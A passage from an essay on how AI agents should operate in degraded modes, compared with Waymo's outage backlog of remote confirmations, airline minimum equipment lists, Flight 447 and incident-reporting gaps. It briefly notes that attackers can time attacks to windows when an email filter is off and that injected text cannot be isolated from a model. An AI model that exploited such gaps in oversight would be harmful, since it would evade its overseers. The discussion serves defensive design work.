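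This confirmation level is sensible for one car at one intersection, but the outage put many cars into it at the same time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the spike in requests caused a backlog that delayed responses and added to congestion. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of the stopped cars blocked emergency crews and public transit.

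A backlog like this grows as long as requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If 25 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 20, then after half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. This can happen even when the staff answer every request as quickly and carefully as usual.

Waymo's outage contradicted the claim that the harm at the lower level stays acceptable for as long as the vehicle remains there. The claim may have held for each car separately, but it did not hold for hundreds of cars that entered the level for the same reason. The hypothetical broken email filter that sent 50 agents to confirmation at once illustrates the same problem.

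Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard if remote staff handle each car as a separate case. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

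Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it was more cautious and had fewer cars. The requests had worked in smaller outages. A company that checks its approvers' workload only once, when it has ten agents, could make the same mistake when it has a thousand.

During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests to remote staff. Fewer requests reduce the backlog but also remove some of the checks. Whether the change is safe depends on how often remote staff had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include.

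### Airliners that fly with known faults

Airliners also take off every day with broken equipment, legally and usually without incident. A minimum equipment list sets out the rules. The aviation authority approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not more lenient. Each entry specifies a piece of equipment that may be out of order, the conditions under which the aircraft may still fly, and a deadline for the repair.

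An airliner may be allowed to leave with a broken weather radar if forecasters expect no thunderstorms along its route. It may also be allowed to fly with one of its two air-conditioning units broken if it stays below a certain altitude. Equipment that affects safety has to work unless it is on the list of items that may be broken at departure. Mechanics record the fault, make the broken equipment safe and label it in the cockpit, and the captain can still refuse the aircraft.

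In the US and Europe, the common deadlines are three, ten and 120 days, and some entries set their own. Deadlines matter because the aircraft may be relying on a backup. If the backup fails at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it fails within T hours of flying is:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

As an invented example, suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and the aircraft flies ten hours a day. The chance of losing the backup before the repair is about 0.3% with a three-day deadline, 1% with ten days and 11% with 120 days. A time limit therefore lets engineers calculate the risk of relying on the backup and compare it with the consequences of losing both units.

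The list also avoids a sudden handover because it applies before departure, when the crew can learn about the fault and plan the flight around it. The pilots of Flight 447 had to work out what was wrong while the aircraft was climbing towards a stall. An agent that starts a task at read-only because its scanner is untested is closer to the crew using the list, while one that loses permissions halfway through a payment is closer to the pilots of Flight 447.

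Airlines have good commercial reasons to accept these rules. Without the list, they would often have to cancel the flight and wait for a part, possibly at an airport with no spare. With it, they can keep earning money from the aircraft and repair it at their own base, and passengers seldom notice. Competing airlines face the same master list, so none can win customers by ignoring it. The repair deadline keeps the reduced operation from becoming permanent.

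### What agents lack

A company could fairly easily copy some of this by checking an agent's parts before each task, telling the user what is unavailable, and setting a deadline. An entry for the invoice agent might allow it to work with an untested version of the scanner for three days, with daily payments capped at $500, and then require it to stop until someone has tested the new version.

Other supports are harder to get for agents. An authority approves the design of an aircraft type and any later changes to it. An agent's tools can change overnight, and the agent may pick up new ones during a task, so nobody can write an entry for every tool in advance.

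Agents also lack reliable failure rates. Manufacturers learn how often a unit fails from long experience with many identical units. An agent's parts have shorter histories, and attacks don't occur at a constant average rate. An attacker who learns that a company runs without its email filter for up to three days after a fault will attack during those days, so the formula for the backup no longer applies.

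The equipment list also depends on a mechanic finding and isolating the fault, for example by disconnecting a faulty radar. An agent often has no faulty part to isolate, only a safety condition that nobody can prove holds. If a model has already read a suspicious sentence, for instance, nobody can isolate that sentence from the model.

Finally, no authority sets a common list of degraded levels for agents. Vendors choose their own restrictions, and users can often turn them off. An aircraft captain, by contrast, may be stricter than the equipment list but may not overrule it. The lack of a common list probably matters most for commercial acceptance, because a shared minimum would make cautious vendors less likely to lose customers to laxer ones.

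### What case reports leave out

A single well-investigated case can disprove a general claim. The Cruise incident showed that pulling over is not always safe, and Flight 447 showed that trained professionals do not always take over smoothly. Cases can also reveal combinations that an experimenter might not think of, such as a stall warning that restarts when the pilot responds correctly.

These incidents can't show whether degraded levels fail one time in ten or one time in a million, because successes leave few public traces. If the invoice agent drops to read-only and an employee fixes the ledger the next morning, nobody posts about it on GitHub. Zhong and colleagues searched for reports of misuse, so they would not have found cases where a restriction prevented the damage.

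The missing successes make degraded operation look worse than it is, but unreported harm can make it look better. In 8% of the file reports where the user's awareness was known, the affected user hadn't noticed the harm, and the case became public only because security researchers described it. Many similar cases were probably never reported.

Companies also control much of the evidence. At a hearing in January 2026, a Waymo representative declined to say how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). By March, city officials were citing the company's figures. In meetings with regulators after the San Francisco accident, Cruise played, or tried to play, a video that showed the pull-over. A law firm's review found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive the regulators, but it also found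 that Cruise staff hadn't pointed out the dragging aloud.

BEA's study of 13 other flights is the best model for filling these gaps, because it examined degraded operation on flights that landed safely. A company could do the same by logging every time an agent drops to a lower level, including the uneventful cases. A record of outcomes alone would have counted all 13 flights as successes, so the log would need to record what the approver looked at and whether the agent tried another route, as well as how the task ended.
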